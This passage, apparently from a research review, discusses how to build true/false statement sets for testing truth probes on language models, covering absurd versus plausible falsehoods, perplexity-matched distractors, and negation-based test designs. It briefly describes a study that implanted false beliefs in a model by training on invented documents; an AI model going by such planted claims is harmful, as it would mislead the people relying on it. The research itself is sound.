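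People can make finer distinctions at the absurd end of the scale. Hu and colleagues wrote 70 openings, each with four endings. They asked 149 people to sort the events into categories, using "nonsense" as the everyday label for "inconceivable". They also asked 50 people to rate each event's likelihood on a slider.

| Category | Example: chilling a drink using ... | Responses that matched the category | Mean likelihood rating (0 to 100) |
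|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Participants usually distinguished impossible statements, which break a law of nature, from inconceivable ones, which mix up categories, but their likelihood ratings for the two did not differ significantly. A test writer who collects only such ratings therefore can't tell which kind a sentence is.

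Sentences near the border between plausible and implausible are harder to judge than those at either extreme. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) used language models to write sets of four sentences in which only the person changes. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field. Eight students of psycholinguistics rated 120 such sentences and disagreed most about those near the border. The best language model used as a judge got only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences right. This is a problem for truth tests because a writer who makes falsehoods more believable has to work close to that border.

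### Impossible and unlikely events in language models

Studies of language models have mostly compared events, not facts about named things, so they mainly inform the coarser levels of the scale. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models, from BERT to MPT, on 1,215 sentence pairs. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so word frequency alone cannot explain the preference. The models less consistently preferred "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny", which is unlikely but possible.

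These models are old, and the pairs left a question open. The better sentence in each pair was typical as well as possible, so a model could have preferred it for either reason. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two, along with a third property, how closely a word is related to its context. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends in one of five words:

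| Final word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

Across 35 models, accuracy was lower whenever the impossible word was related to the context. The hardest comparison was between words like "guest" and words like "medication". No model tested on it did better than chance in English or Mandarin, and on average the models gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time.

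Michaelov and colleagues also followed the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally improved, but on this one it never rose above chance, even in the largest models. An absurd sentence can therefore have a fairly high text probability.

The evidence is limited to 154 pairs for each English comparison and 57 for each Mandarin one, and to one kind of impossible sentence, in which a lifeless thing fills a role that requires a living one. Word frequency also affected the results, but relatedness still had an effect after Michaelov and colleagues accounted for frequency.

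Hu and colleagues got a more favourable result with their own sentences. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is higher for less expected text. In five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was highest for ungrammatical ones, such as "chilling a drink using onto". A model that only counts word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens did not reliably separate the first four categories, so the neural models had learned more than which words occur together.

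The two findings are compatible. A sigh has nothing to do with baking, so a model could get the order right in Hu and colleagues' sentences partly by tracking relatedness. Michaelov and colleagues chose words for which relatedness would give the wrong order.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the same distinctions in the activations at the final full stop. For every two categories, they computed a direction as in Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe, then used it to classify sentence pairs from other datasets. In models with at least two billion parameters, this method did at least as well as sentence probability, even on pairs chosen to mislead. One such pair matches "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" with a possible but unrelated alternative ending in "traveler". The activations thus contained information about possibility that sentence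 probability did not reliably show.

Coarse distinctions appeared first. Directions could already separate inconceivable sentences from the rest in smaller models, in earlier layers and earlier in training. The distinction between improbable and impossible sentences appeared last.

A truth probe trained on absurd falsehoods could therefore learn a direction for absurdity. Even fairly small models seem to contain such a direction, but Lepori and colleagues did not test whether truth probes learn it.

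### What absurd falsehoods can test

Suppose a detector has no information about where any city is but can tell countries from other things. It gives a score of 1 to every statement that ends in a country and 0 to every other statement. Let a be the share of false statements that are absurd. A true statement always beats an absurd one and always ties with the other false ones, and a tie counts as one half, so

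$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

The detector scores 0.75 if half the falsehoods are absurd and 0.9 if four-fifths are. Most readers would take a score of 0.9 as strong evidence of a truth signal.

Rough associations raise the score further. If the false statements are divided equally among the four lower grades in the Lyon table, the detector that uses only categories scores 0.75. One that can also rule out distant countries from the sound of a city's name scores 0.875, even though it has no information about which country any city is in. On close falsehoods alone, both detectors score 0.5.

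High scores on absurd falsehoods don't establish that a model has learned the facts, or that a signal follows them, because a model can reject "Tuesday" as the location of every city on the list without having learned where any of them is. This holds even if telling a day from a place counts as knowledge of the world. The line between word meaning and world knowledge is hard to draw, and the readers of the Dutch sentences used both at the same time.

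Absurd falsehoods remain useful as a sanity check. Any truth signal has to rank "Lyon is in France" above "Lyon is in Tuesday", so a signal that can't do this isn't worth testing on harder pairs. An AUROC near 0.5 on these pairs can also mean that the researcher read the activations from the wrong token or layer. A value near 0 suggests that the labels are reversed.

The check is stricter if some of the absurd fillers are related to the subject. "The city of Lyon is in silk" is absurd even though Lyon was long famous for its silk, and "medication" works in much the same way in the sentence about the cure. Meaningless strings are less suitable because they are unlike the ordinary statements a probe is trained on, and because a string that is neither true nor false has no correct score. Researchers need to score absurd items of any kind separately, since each one mixed into the main set makes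 it easier to do well without the facts.

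## Choosing false statements by measured plausibility

A test writer can see that "Lyon is in Switzerland" is a more plausible falsehood than "Lyon is in Tuesday", but can't make that judgement by hand for thousands of facts. The writer's sense of what is plausible may also differ from the probabilities the model assigns. Servedio and colleagues therefore measured plausibility with the model under test. Using the tables behind Azaria and Mitchell's True-False dataset, they chose wrong values that made each false sentence about as likely under the model as the true one, instead of picking them at random.

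### The selection procedure

A script handles one true statement at a time, such as "Tantalum has the symbol Ta".

1. It collects every value the table contains for this property, here every element's symbol, and puts each into the template. The resulting sentences, including the true one, form the set C.
2. It computes the perplexity PP(c) of each sentence c, using the same model whose activations the probe will read.
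3. It drops the fact unless the true sentence is among the α|C| sentences with the lowest perplexity, where |C| is the number of candidates.
4. It keeps the false sentences for which PP(c) < (1 + β) PP(true). These form a smaller set, C*.
5. It converts their perplexities into sampling probabilities and draws one sentence.

For the last step, the script rescales perplexity so that the lowest value in C becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then gives lower values a larger weight and divides each weight by the total:

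$$\mathrm{Norm}(c)=\frac{PP(c)-\min_{C}PP}{\max_{C}PP-\min_{C}PP},\qquad s(c)=e^{-\mathrm{Norm}(c)},\qquad P(c)=\frac{s(c)}{\sum_{c'\in C^{*}}s(c')}$$

Before drawing, the method keeps at most the ten most probable candidates (top-k sampling), then narrows these to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 (nucleus sampling). Servedio and colleagues set both α and β to 0.1.

The third step is a rough check of whether the model has learned the fact. Servedio and colleagues assume it hasn't if it assigns the true sentence a very low probability. They set the cutoff at a tenth of the candidates, rather than a fixed number, because some properties have hundreds of values and others only a few. This works badly for the shortest lists. An element's standard state has three possible values, and a tenth of three is less than one, so every such fact is excluded unless the script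 rounds up.

Suppose a table has 40 candidates with perplexities from 19 to 80. The true sentence has a perplexity of 20, the second lowest, which puts it in the lowest tenth (4 of 40), so the fact stays in. The limit for false sentences is 1.1 × 20 = 22, and three false sentences fall below it.

| Perplexity of the falsehood | Rescaled | Weight | Sampling probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 1 | 0.342 |
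| 21 | 2/61 = 0.033 | 0.968 | 0.331 |
| 21.8 | 2.8/61 = 0.046 | 0.955 | 0.327 |

All three pass the last two filters, since there are fewer than ten and the first two probabilities add up to only 0.673. The script then draws from them almost evenly. The cut-off has removed 36 of the 39 falsehoods, while the weighting shifts each remaining one's chance of being drawn by less than a percentage point from one third.

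The weighting favors low-perplexity falsehoods only weakly, because rescaled perplexity runs from 0 to 1 and the weights therefore run from 1 down to 1/e, or about 0.37. Without the cut-off, the script would still be more than a third as likely to draw the falsehood with a perplexity of 80 as the one at 19. For anyone adapting the method, the choice of β matters more than the weighting.

### What the cut-off lets through

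Ten per cent sounds strict, but perplexity is an average over tokens, so small differences in perplexity can be large differences in probability. For a true and a false sentence of N tokens each, the condition in step 4 is the same as

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}<(1+\beta)^{N}$$

With β at 0.1, the true sentence can be at most 2.6 times as probable as the false one if both have ten tokens, and 6.7 times if both have twenty. Longer templates are therefore matched more loosely. OPT-6.7b gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" about sixty times the probability of the same sentence with "baseball", and that ratio would be within the limit only if both sentences had at least 43 tokens.

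There is no lower limit on a false statement's perplexity, so a false statement also passes if its perplexity is much lower than that of the true one. Servedio and colleagues report that their false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones. The resulting set is not exactly matched, but the imbalance is useful because a probe that treated low-perplexity text as true would tend to score below chance.

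The procedure replaced "Tantalum has the symbol Cs" with "Tantalum has the symbol Tm", which starts with the right letter. For "The crocodile has a habitat of freshwater", random replacement had produced "various", which isn't a habitat. Using Llama 2 7B, the procedure chose "grassland/savanna" instead. This is a habitat, but most people could reject it from a rough idea of what a crocodile is. Low perplexity may reflect only that the words belong to the same subject, as Michaelov and colleagues found with impossible events.

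Servedio and colleagues also noticed that the models gave some fillers a lower perplexity whatever the subject. A script that selects for low perplexity will use those fillers repeatedly in false statements, which undoes the balance that rotation achieves. One remedy is to swap fillers between two subjects only when both resulting false statements pass the cut-off. This restores the balance but excludes any subject without a suitable partner.

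### What happened to the probes

Servedio and colleagues retrained Azaria and Mitchell's probe on both versions of the data, each time leaving out the topic being tested. The table gives accuracies for layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the best layer. It omits the scientific facts, which had no source table to draw new values from.

| Topic | Trained and tested on the old set | Trained on the old set, tested on the matched set | Trained and tested on the matched set | Statements in the matched set |
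|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.922 | 0.894 | 0.930 | 674 |
| Inventions | 0.894 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 336 |
| Elements | 0.694 | 0.680 | 0.662 | 118 |
| Animals | 0.777 | 0.584 | 0.632 | 116 |
| Companies | 0.866 | 0.777 | 0.827 | 326 |
| Mean | 0.831 | 0.745 | 0.769 | |

Servedio and colleagues emphasise that the two kinds of training give similar results. On the matched set, a probe trained on random falsehoods scores 0.745 and one trained on matched falsehoods scores 0.769. They conclude that the probes generalise to statements with different perplexities. They also take this as support for the idea that activations contain information about truth that isn't obvious from the model's probabilities.

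Both conclusions seem reasonable, since 0.745 is well above chance on a set where perplexity alone would mislead. But the drop from 0.831 also matters, because changing only the test statements cuts the old probe's margin over chance by about a quarter.

Scores fell mostly where one would expect if absurd false statements had inflated the old ones. They fell most for animals, the topic that included the flying zebra. They fell little for elements and cities, where the random false statements already replaced one symbol with another or one country with another.

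The small sets make the individual figures uncertain. With 116 animal statements, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from chance to about 0.67. The fall from 0.777 is too large to be sampling error. The mean counts each topic equally. Accuracy on the matched set is 0.81 when weighted by the number of statements, because cities make up 43% of the set.

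The new test sets differ from the old ones in more than their false statements. The filters reduced the animal statements from 1,008 to 116, so the two columns of scores cover largely different facts. The city statements now all use one template, because Servedio and colleagues removed an easy type that only said whether a name belonged to a city or a country. A cleaner comparison would score each surviving true statement against both its old random partner and its new matched one.

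The advantage of training on matched data also reversed at layer 24, where the probe trained on the old set did better on the matched statements (0.708 against 0.642), possibly because it had more than three times as much training data. The older model OPT-6.7b showed a similar drop at its best layer, from 0.715 to 0.648. At layer 16, its probe scored 0.382 on animals. A score that far below chance could mean that the probe partly tracked plausibility in a set where the false statements were more plausible than the true ones, but a single result on 114 statements can't establish this.

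### Falsehoods from the model's own mistakes

Templates limit how natural a falsehood can be, so Servedio and colleagues also collected errors that the models made. They took questions from TriviaQA, which draws on 14 quiz websites, and sampled ten full-sentence answers to each. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the official one. They kept the questions that the tested model got right about half the time, because they reasoned that it had some knowledge of these facts but also tended to get them wrong.

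A model's false answers can be so plausible that few test writers would find better ones in a table. For example, when prompted for the name of Guinevere's husband, Llama 2 7B sometimes gave Arthur and sometimes Lancelot, her lover in the legend.

Probes did poorly on these statements even when trained on others of the same kind. For Llama 2 7B at layer 16, mean accuracy was 0.594, and adjusting the cut-off didn't help. On similar sets made from two other question collections, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, accuracy was mostly between 0.5 and 0.55. One probe scored "Roquefort cheese is made from cow's milk" at 0.851 and the true version, with sheep's milk, at 0.794. It scored a reworded true version, "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'", at only 0.488.

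The fall from 0.769 to 0.594 can't be attributed to more plausible falsehoods alone, because the two sets differ in other ways. As the cheese sentences show, the wording now varies freely, so the statements are no longer minimal pairs and a probe has to handle differences in phrasing that are unrelated to truth. By design, the selection rule also picks facts that the model has not learned reliably, since it gets them wrong half the time. The quiz questions also cover many subjects, while the matched set filled fixed templates on five topics.

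The labels are also less certain because they come from another model, but this probably isn't the main cause of the lower accuracy. If a probe were right 74.5% of the time and a share e of the test labels were wrong at random, its measured accuracy would be 0.745 − 0.49e. About 31% of the labels would have to be wrong to lower it to 0.594.

### Wrong options from exams

A multiple-choice question only works if its wrong options are plausible enough to tempt students who have half-learned the subject. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers turned wrong options from MMMLU into statements to test whether chatbots correct their users' factual errors. MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

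The conversion works for questions that end in an unfinished sentence or contain a blank. For example, "Beijing is the capital of ..." has four answer options, so it yields one true statement and three false ones. Other formats need rewriting, which the researchers considered unreliable for Hindi and Yoruba.

The researchers kept 1,756 of 3,423 suitable items after cleaning. They removed long passages, options such as "none of the above", and questions that ask which answer is most likely, since their options don't make sense as separate claims. They also fixed capitalization and punctuation. Hindi speakers on the team found the supplied translations so poor that they replaced them with new machine translations.

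A clear advantage of exam options over perplexity matching is that every model gets the same statements, because exam writers chose the options without reference to the model under test. By contrast, Servedio and colleagues' procedure produced 336 statements about inventions for Llama 2 7B and only 202 for OPT-6.7b, which makes the two models harder to compare.

Some wrong options are still easy to reject, such as Japan and Thailand for Beijing, which a reader can rule out with very little geography. With three falsehoods to every truth, a detector that labels everything false is right 75% of the time, so the baseline for accuracy is 75% instead of 50%, though the baseline for AUROC doesn't change. A model's training text may also include well-known exam questions with their answers. A test writer could measure the perplexity of all three wrong options and keep the one whose perplexity is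 closest to that of the true option, which would combine a human's choice of falsehood with a check on likelihood.

### Which measure of plausibility to trust

Human ratings are the obvious standard, since plausibility is about what people would accept. They also let researchers measure one quality at a time. Lepori and colleagues used a collection of 2,000 sentences that people had rated separately on qualities such as grammaticality and how easy they were to imagine. Perplexity combines these qualities into one number. Haller and colleagues used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a statement had become after rewording that did not change its plausibility as a claim.

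For facts, however, human raters' knowledge can skew their plausibility ratings. Someone who knows that Lyon is in France will rate "Lyon is in Switzerland" as implausible because it is false. To measure how believable the sentence is to someone who hasn't checked it, the researcher needs raters who don't know the answer, and has to confirm that they don't.

The wording of the question put to raters also matters. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of human ratings. In one, people rated how common it is for, say, an actor to win an award. In the other, they rated how plausible a sentence was, meaning how likely it was to occur in the real world. The first question is about typicality, and anyone building a test for truth shouldn't treat the two as interchangeable.

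A cheaper option is to ask a language model for ratings. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues compared this with log probability on about 2,000 sentences, using three model families with seven billion parameters each. Log probability usually favoured the more plausible sentence in a pair, with accuracies from 0.71 to 0.97 depending on the model and the type of sentence. Asking the models directly gave erratic results. On one set of sentences, the instruction-trained version of Mistral scored 0.84 when asked to choose the more plausible of two sentences, compared with 0.73 using its log probabilities. It scored only 0.50 with a differently worded prompt that showed it one sentence at a time. The other two families were at chance with every prompt. These are small models from 2023, so the results are little evidence of how well a current large model would rate plausibility, but the variation between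 prompts suggests testing several before relying on one.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) later trained a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on thousands of invented documents that supported a false claim about the world, then tested whether the model had adopted it. Their 24 claims ranged from "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" to small changes in recent news. They wanted to know whether a claim's plausibility to the model before training predicted how well the training would work.

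They measured plausibility in two ways. First, they asked the untrained model to rate each claim from 1 (impossible) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). These ratings predicted success only weakly. Second, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about the claim and recorded the log probability of the false option relative to the true one. This predicted most of their measures of success with an r² near 0.6, so it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims.

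For building test sets, this favours log probability over asking the model, though the figure is approximate because it comes from only 24 claims. Log probability also measures something slightly different from plausibility. A low probability for the false option may mean that the claim sounds odd, or that the model has firmly learned the true answer. Either would make the false claim harder to implant, so we can't tell from the successful prediction which one was responsible.

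### Can the match be too close?

The same ambiguity leads to the main objection to perplexity matching. A model that has learned where Lyon is will give "France" a high probability after "The city of Lyon is in", partly because of that knowledge. A test that admits only falsehoods with nearly the same probability therefore removes some of what it is meant to measure.

Suppose a model has seen 100 facts. For 60 of them, it gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and the best wrong answer 2%. For the other 40, it gives the correct answer 30% and the best wrong answer 25%. If the sentences have ten tokens, the cut-off allows a ratio of at most 2.6 between the two probabilities. The first 60 facts all drop out because their ratio is 45, and the 40 uncertain ones all stay because theirs is 1.2.

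A truth signal that is always right about the 60 known facts and at chance on the rest would score 80% on the full collection and 50% on the matched set. The drop looks just like an absurdity detector failing on more plausible false statements, even though this signal does not detect absurdity.

The procedure's knowledge check doesn't prevent this. In the worked example, the true sentence passed by ranking second out of 40, behind a false sentence. If the sentences have ten tokens, the model assigns the false sentence about 1.7 times the probability of the true one, so passing the check is weak evidence of knowledge. Servedio and colleagues list perplexity's reliability as a limitation, citing evidence that models often assign similar perplexities to sentences that were and weren't in their training data.

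The drop from 0.831 to 0.745 could therefore have two causes, more believable falsehoods and less well-known facts, and the published figures don't separate them.

The best argument for close matching is that a truth signal is of little use if it works only when sentence probability would have given the same answer. To learn whether activations add anything, researchers have to test cases where probability is uninformative, and in some of those cases activations do help.

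Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three models questions about company accounts and sampled eight more answers to each question. He called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. He then compared how well a linear probe and the model's outputs (its log probabilities and P(True)) separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUROCs on FinQA, the larger of his two question sets.

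| Model | Confident answers: best output signal | Confident answers: probe | Unsure answers: best output signal | Unsure answers: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.766 | 0.669 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.730 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.755 | 0.651 | 0.715 |

The probe's lead was larger among confident answers (0.13 to 0.15) than among unsure ones (0.05 to 0.06). Its score still correlated with correctness, at 0.23 to 0.38, after Wang controlled for every measure of confidence. So the activations contained information that the outputs didn't, at least for these questions.

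Some of that information may not concern truth. A copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights has learned nothing, yet a probe trained on it reached 0.625 from surface features of the text. Wang therefore uses about 0.63 as his baseline instead of 0.5, and 0.701 looks modest by comparison. His second question set had too few confident errors to establish an advantage.

In code generation, the advantage mostly disappears. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for a probe on the model DiffuCoder, compared with 0.838 for a simple measure of the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and log probability scored 0.703. Both studies concern answers that a model wrote itself, not matched statements, but they show that activations may add little to probability.

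### Reporting results by band

As a compromise, a truth test can keep pairs with all degrees of plausibility and report each range separately, so that an average doesn't hide differences between ranges. In Wang's table, for example, the probe's lead over the best output signal for Qwen3-8B was 0.094 across all FinQA answers, but 0.151 in one group and 0.053 in the other.

The writer could divide the model's probability for the true statement by its probability for the false one, then sort pairs into four bands by this ratio: less than one third, one third to 3, 3 to 30, and more than 30. For each band, the report should give the number of pairs, the score of the truth signal and the score from probability alone. Choosing the more probable statement as the true one is right for every pair in the top two bands and wrong for every pair in the lowest. In the band from one third to 3, it is right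 about half the time if the true and false statements are each more probable equally often.

Each true statement should have a false partner in as many plausibility bands as possible. "Lyon is in France" might be paired with "Lyon is in Switzerland" in one band and "Lyon is in Japan" in another. Then a lower score in the closer band can't come from using a different set of true statements. Well-known facts will often have no partner in the closest bands, and the writer should report how many are missing instead of dropping those facts without saying so.

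A second, smaller model can help choose the false statements. It may have learned that French-sounding names go with France and its neighbours without having learned where Lyon is. Matching statements on its probabilities controls for such associations while mostly preserving the differences that come from the larger model's knowledge. The larger model will still give the true statement a higher probability in many pairs, so a probe must still beat those probabilities as a baseline.

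The lowest band, where the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, is the most informative because a signal that follows probability fails there. Such pairs aren't rare, since GPT-2 XL favored the false answer in more than a fifth of the CounterFact records that Meng and colleagues tested. Many of those records will involve facts that GPT-2 XL never learned, so a wrong score on them isn't evidence against a truth signal.

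## Negation and other ways to separate truth from likelihood

The word "not" can make a false ending likelier than a true one, even for facts that the model has learned well. Marks and Tegmark found that after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives France a higher probability than any other country. A test writer who can't make true and false statements equally likely can therefore use negation to make the false ones likelier in half of the set.

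With negation, one fact and one wrong country produce four statements.

| Statement | Label | Are the two names closely associated? | Contains "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | true | yes | no |
| The city of Paris is in Spain | false | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France | false | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Spain | true | no | yes |

A detector that responds only to association has an AUROC of 1 on the affirmative statements, 0 on the negated ones, and 0.5 on all four together. A detector that responds only to "not" also scores 0.5 on all four, because each polarity has one true and one false statement.

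Adding the two signals together doesn't help. Suppose a score gives Paris and France the value g_F, Paris and Spain the value g_S, and each polarity a value h. Then the two true statements have the same total as the two false ones:

$$(g_F+h_{\text{is}})+(g_S+h_{\text{is not}})=(g_S+h_{\text{is}})+(g_F+h_{\text{is not}})$$

Unless there are ties, such a score gets exactly two of the four true-false comparisons right, whatever the values are. The four forms therefore also balance combinations such as Paris and France, which rotation can't do.

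A score based on word association can still separate all the true statements from the false ones if it is reversed whenever the sentence contains "not". A linear probe can't perform that reversal if the activations hold association and negation only as separate signals, so its success suggests that the model has already combined them. A probe with hidden layers could learn the reversal itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the model.

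### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann used negation to test Azaria and Mitchell's method on LLaMA 30B, which has 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They negated statements from two of the topics, scientific facts and companies, so "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. For each topic and layer, they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate one.

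| Accuracy on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Negated facts | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Negated facts, after more training | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Negated companies | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Negated companies, after more training | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

An accuracy of 0.373 is more informative than one of about 0.5, which a probe would score if it had lost its signal. This probe was wrong on 63% of the negated facts, as would be expected if it partly followed association.

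For the rows marked "after more training", Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative version of every test statement to the training data, along with negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy rose only to between 0.53 and 0.63. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly different sentences. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the shorter version of their paper, lists "true and contains no negation" as one candidate.

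The extra training was a weak remedy, though. For the test on negated facts, it added only 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so a probe that ignored "not" would lose very little training accuracy. The layers may also have been a poor choice. A reader of the shorter version replied that his best probe for a later model, Llama 3.3 70B, was at layer 22 of 80. The experiment shows that Azaria and Mitchell's method can fail on negation, but it doesn't show that the model's activations lack a signal that works for both affirmative and negated statements.

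### Sets in which likelihood and truth disagree

Marks and Tegmark looked for a signal of truth that is separate from likelihood. They built small sets of simple statements, each set with one topic and one template, and made opposite versions of several sets. Most later work follows this pattern. Adding "not" changes the correlation between truth and log probability from 0.85 to −0.63 in the city set and from 0.95 to −0.89 in the Spanish translation set.

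Another two sets make opposite claims without using the word "not". Both compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. One uses "larger", as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the other uses "smaller". Each has 1,980 statements. Marks and Tegmark also joined statements about cities with "and" or "or" to test whether a probe would work on a different sentence structure.

*The Geometry of Truth* also includes a set of 10,000 passages that are not labeled true or false. Each begins with up to 100 tokens of unprompted text from the first-generation LLaMA 13B, such as part of a blurb for a knitwear market report, and ends with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained to tell these endings apart can learn about likelihood without seeing any truth labels. If truth probes detected only likelihood, this probe should classify true and false statements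 about as well as they do.

A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well on the Spanish translations, where likely statements are nearly always true. It did worse than chance on sets where likely statements tend to be false. Marks and Tegmark infer that the models' activations contain information related to truth beyond the plausibility of the text. This is a convincing argument against likelihood in general, but it is less conclusive about close association between names. The 100th most likely token in a piece of marketing copy can be wrong in many ways, including grammar, that have nothing to do with whether two names belong together.

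The opposites are the better test for association. Marks and Tegmark suppose that activations contain one feature that correlates with truth in all statements and another, such as close association, that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use both. If so, adding the opposites to the training data should make the probe rely on the first feature and improve its results on other sets.

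Adding negated cities to the training data improved accuracy, but most of the gain came on negated translations, which might only mean that the probe had now encountered "not". The comparisons are clearer evidence, because adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also raised average accuracy on the other sets, which look nothing like number comparisons. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

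How closely the truth directions for statements and their opposites align depends on the layer and the size of the model. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two were at right angles, and later still they lined up. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one. A failure on negation at one layer of one model therefore may not occur at other layers or in other models.

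### A likelihood direction that changed the model's answers

To test whether the model uses the information their probes detect, Marks and Tegmark altered its activations and observed its answers. They gave Llama 2 two labelled examples, then a Spanish translation followed by "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the activations when the translation was false and subtracted it when the translation was true. The direction was scaled so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one.

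The table gives the shift for mass-mean directions as a share of the model's normal gap between true and false statements. A value of 0 means no change, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

| Training data for the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
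| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The last row fits their case poorly. A direction computed without any facts moved the models about 70% of the way from FALSE to TRUE, and in the larger model it worked better than the direction from cities.

Marks and Tegmark point out that they ran the intervention on Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide. A direction that makes a statement seem more likely might make the model more willing to call it true. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would help show whether the direction represents truth or likelihood, because a likelihood direction should push the answers the wrong way there, while a truth direction should still push them the right way. Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. The effect also depended on how they computed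 the direction, since logistic regression on the same text moved the 13-billion-parameter model by only 0.05 and 0.08. So likelihood does not explain how truth probes classify statements, but it may still contribute to how the model reaches its answer.

### A separate direction for polarity

Marks and Tegmark showed that training on both polarities helps, but not whether the model has one direction for truth or a different one for each type of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are enough. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activations as

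$$\hat{a}=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where μ is the average for the set of statements, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with polarity.

The equation explains the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. The difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will tend to learn the sum, t_G + t_P. How well that works on negated statements depends on

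$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2$$

If the two directions are equally long, the probe drops to chance. If t_P is longer, it gets negated statements backwards.

Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5). A probe that has learned their sum gives these scores:

| Form | Position | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
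| Negated, true | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

Bürger and colleagues used least squares to estimate both directions from affirmative and negated statements on each of six topics, then tested them on a topic they had left out. In Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both polarities. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Five other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

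The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so t_P marks the statements that name the right country. A direction that tracked close association would mark the same statements. The number comparisons fit the idea that t_P tracks association, because their true and false statements separated along t_G but not along t_P, and "fifty-one" has no particular association with "sixty-seven". Bürger and colleagues instead think this result occurs because the model doesn't categorise every statement as affirmative or negated.

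After Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions from the training activations, another direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They suspect this direction reflects features that correlate with truth only within one topic. A probe could therefore still score well on a four-way set about cities alone by using something other than truth in general, which is a reason to include several topics.

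The cut-off between true and false can also cause errors. One of their classifiers labelled about 200 false city statements as true, even though t_G ranked every true city statement above every false one. Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs, so another of their classifiers adjusts the cut-off using a direction that distinguishes the two. It was right on 94% of statements about unseen topics. Ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement got 95%, so on new topics the balanced training data mattered more than the choice of classifier.

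### Four forms of the same fact

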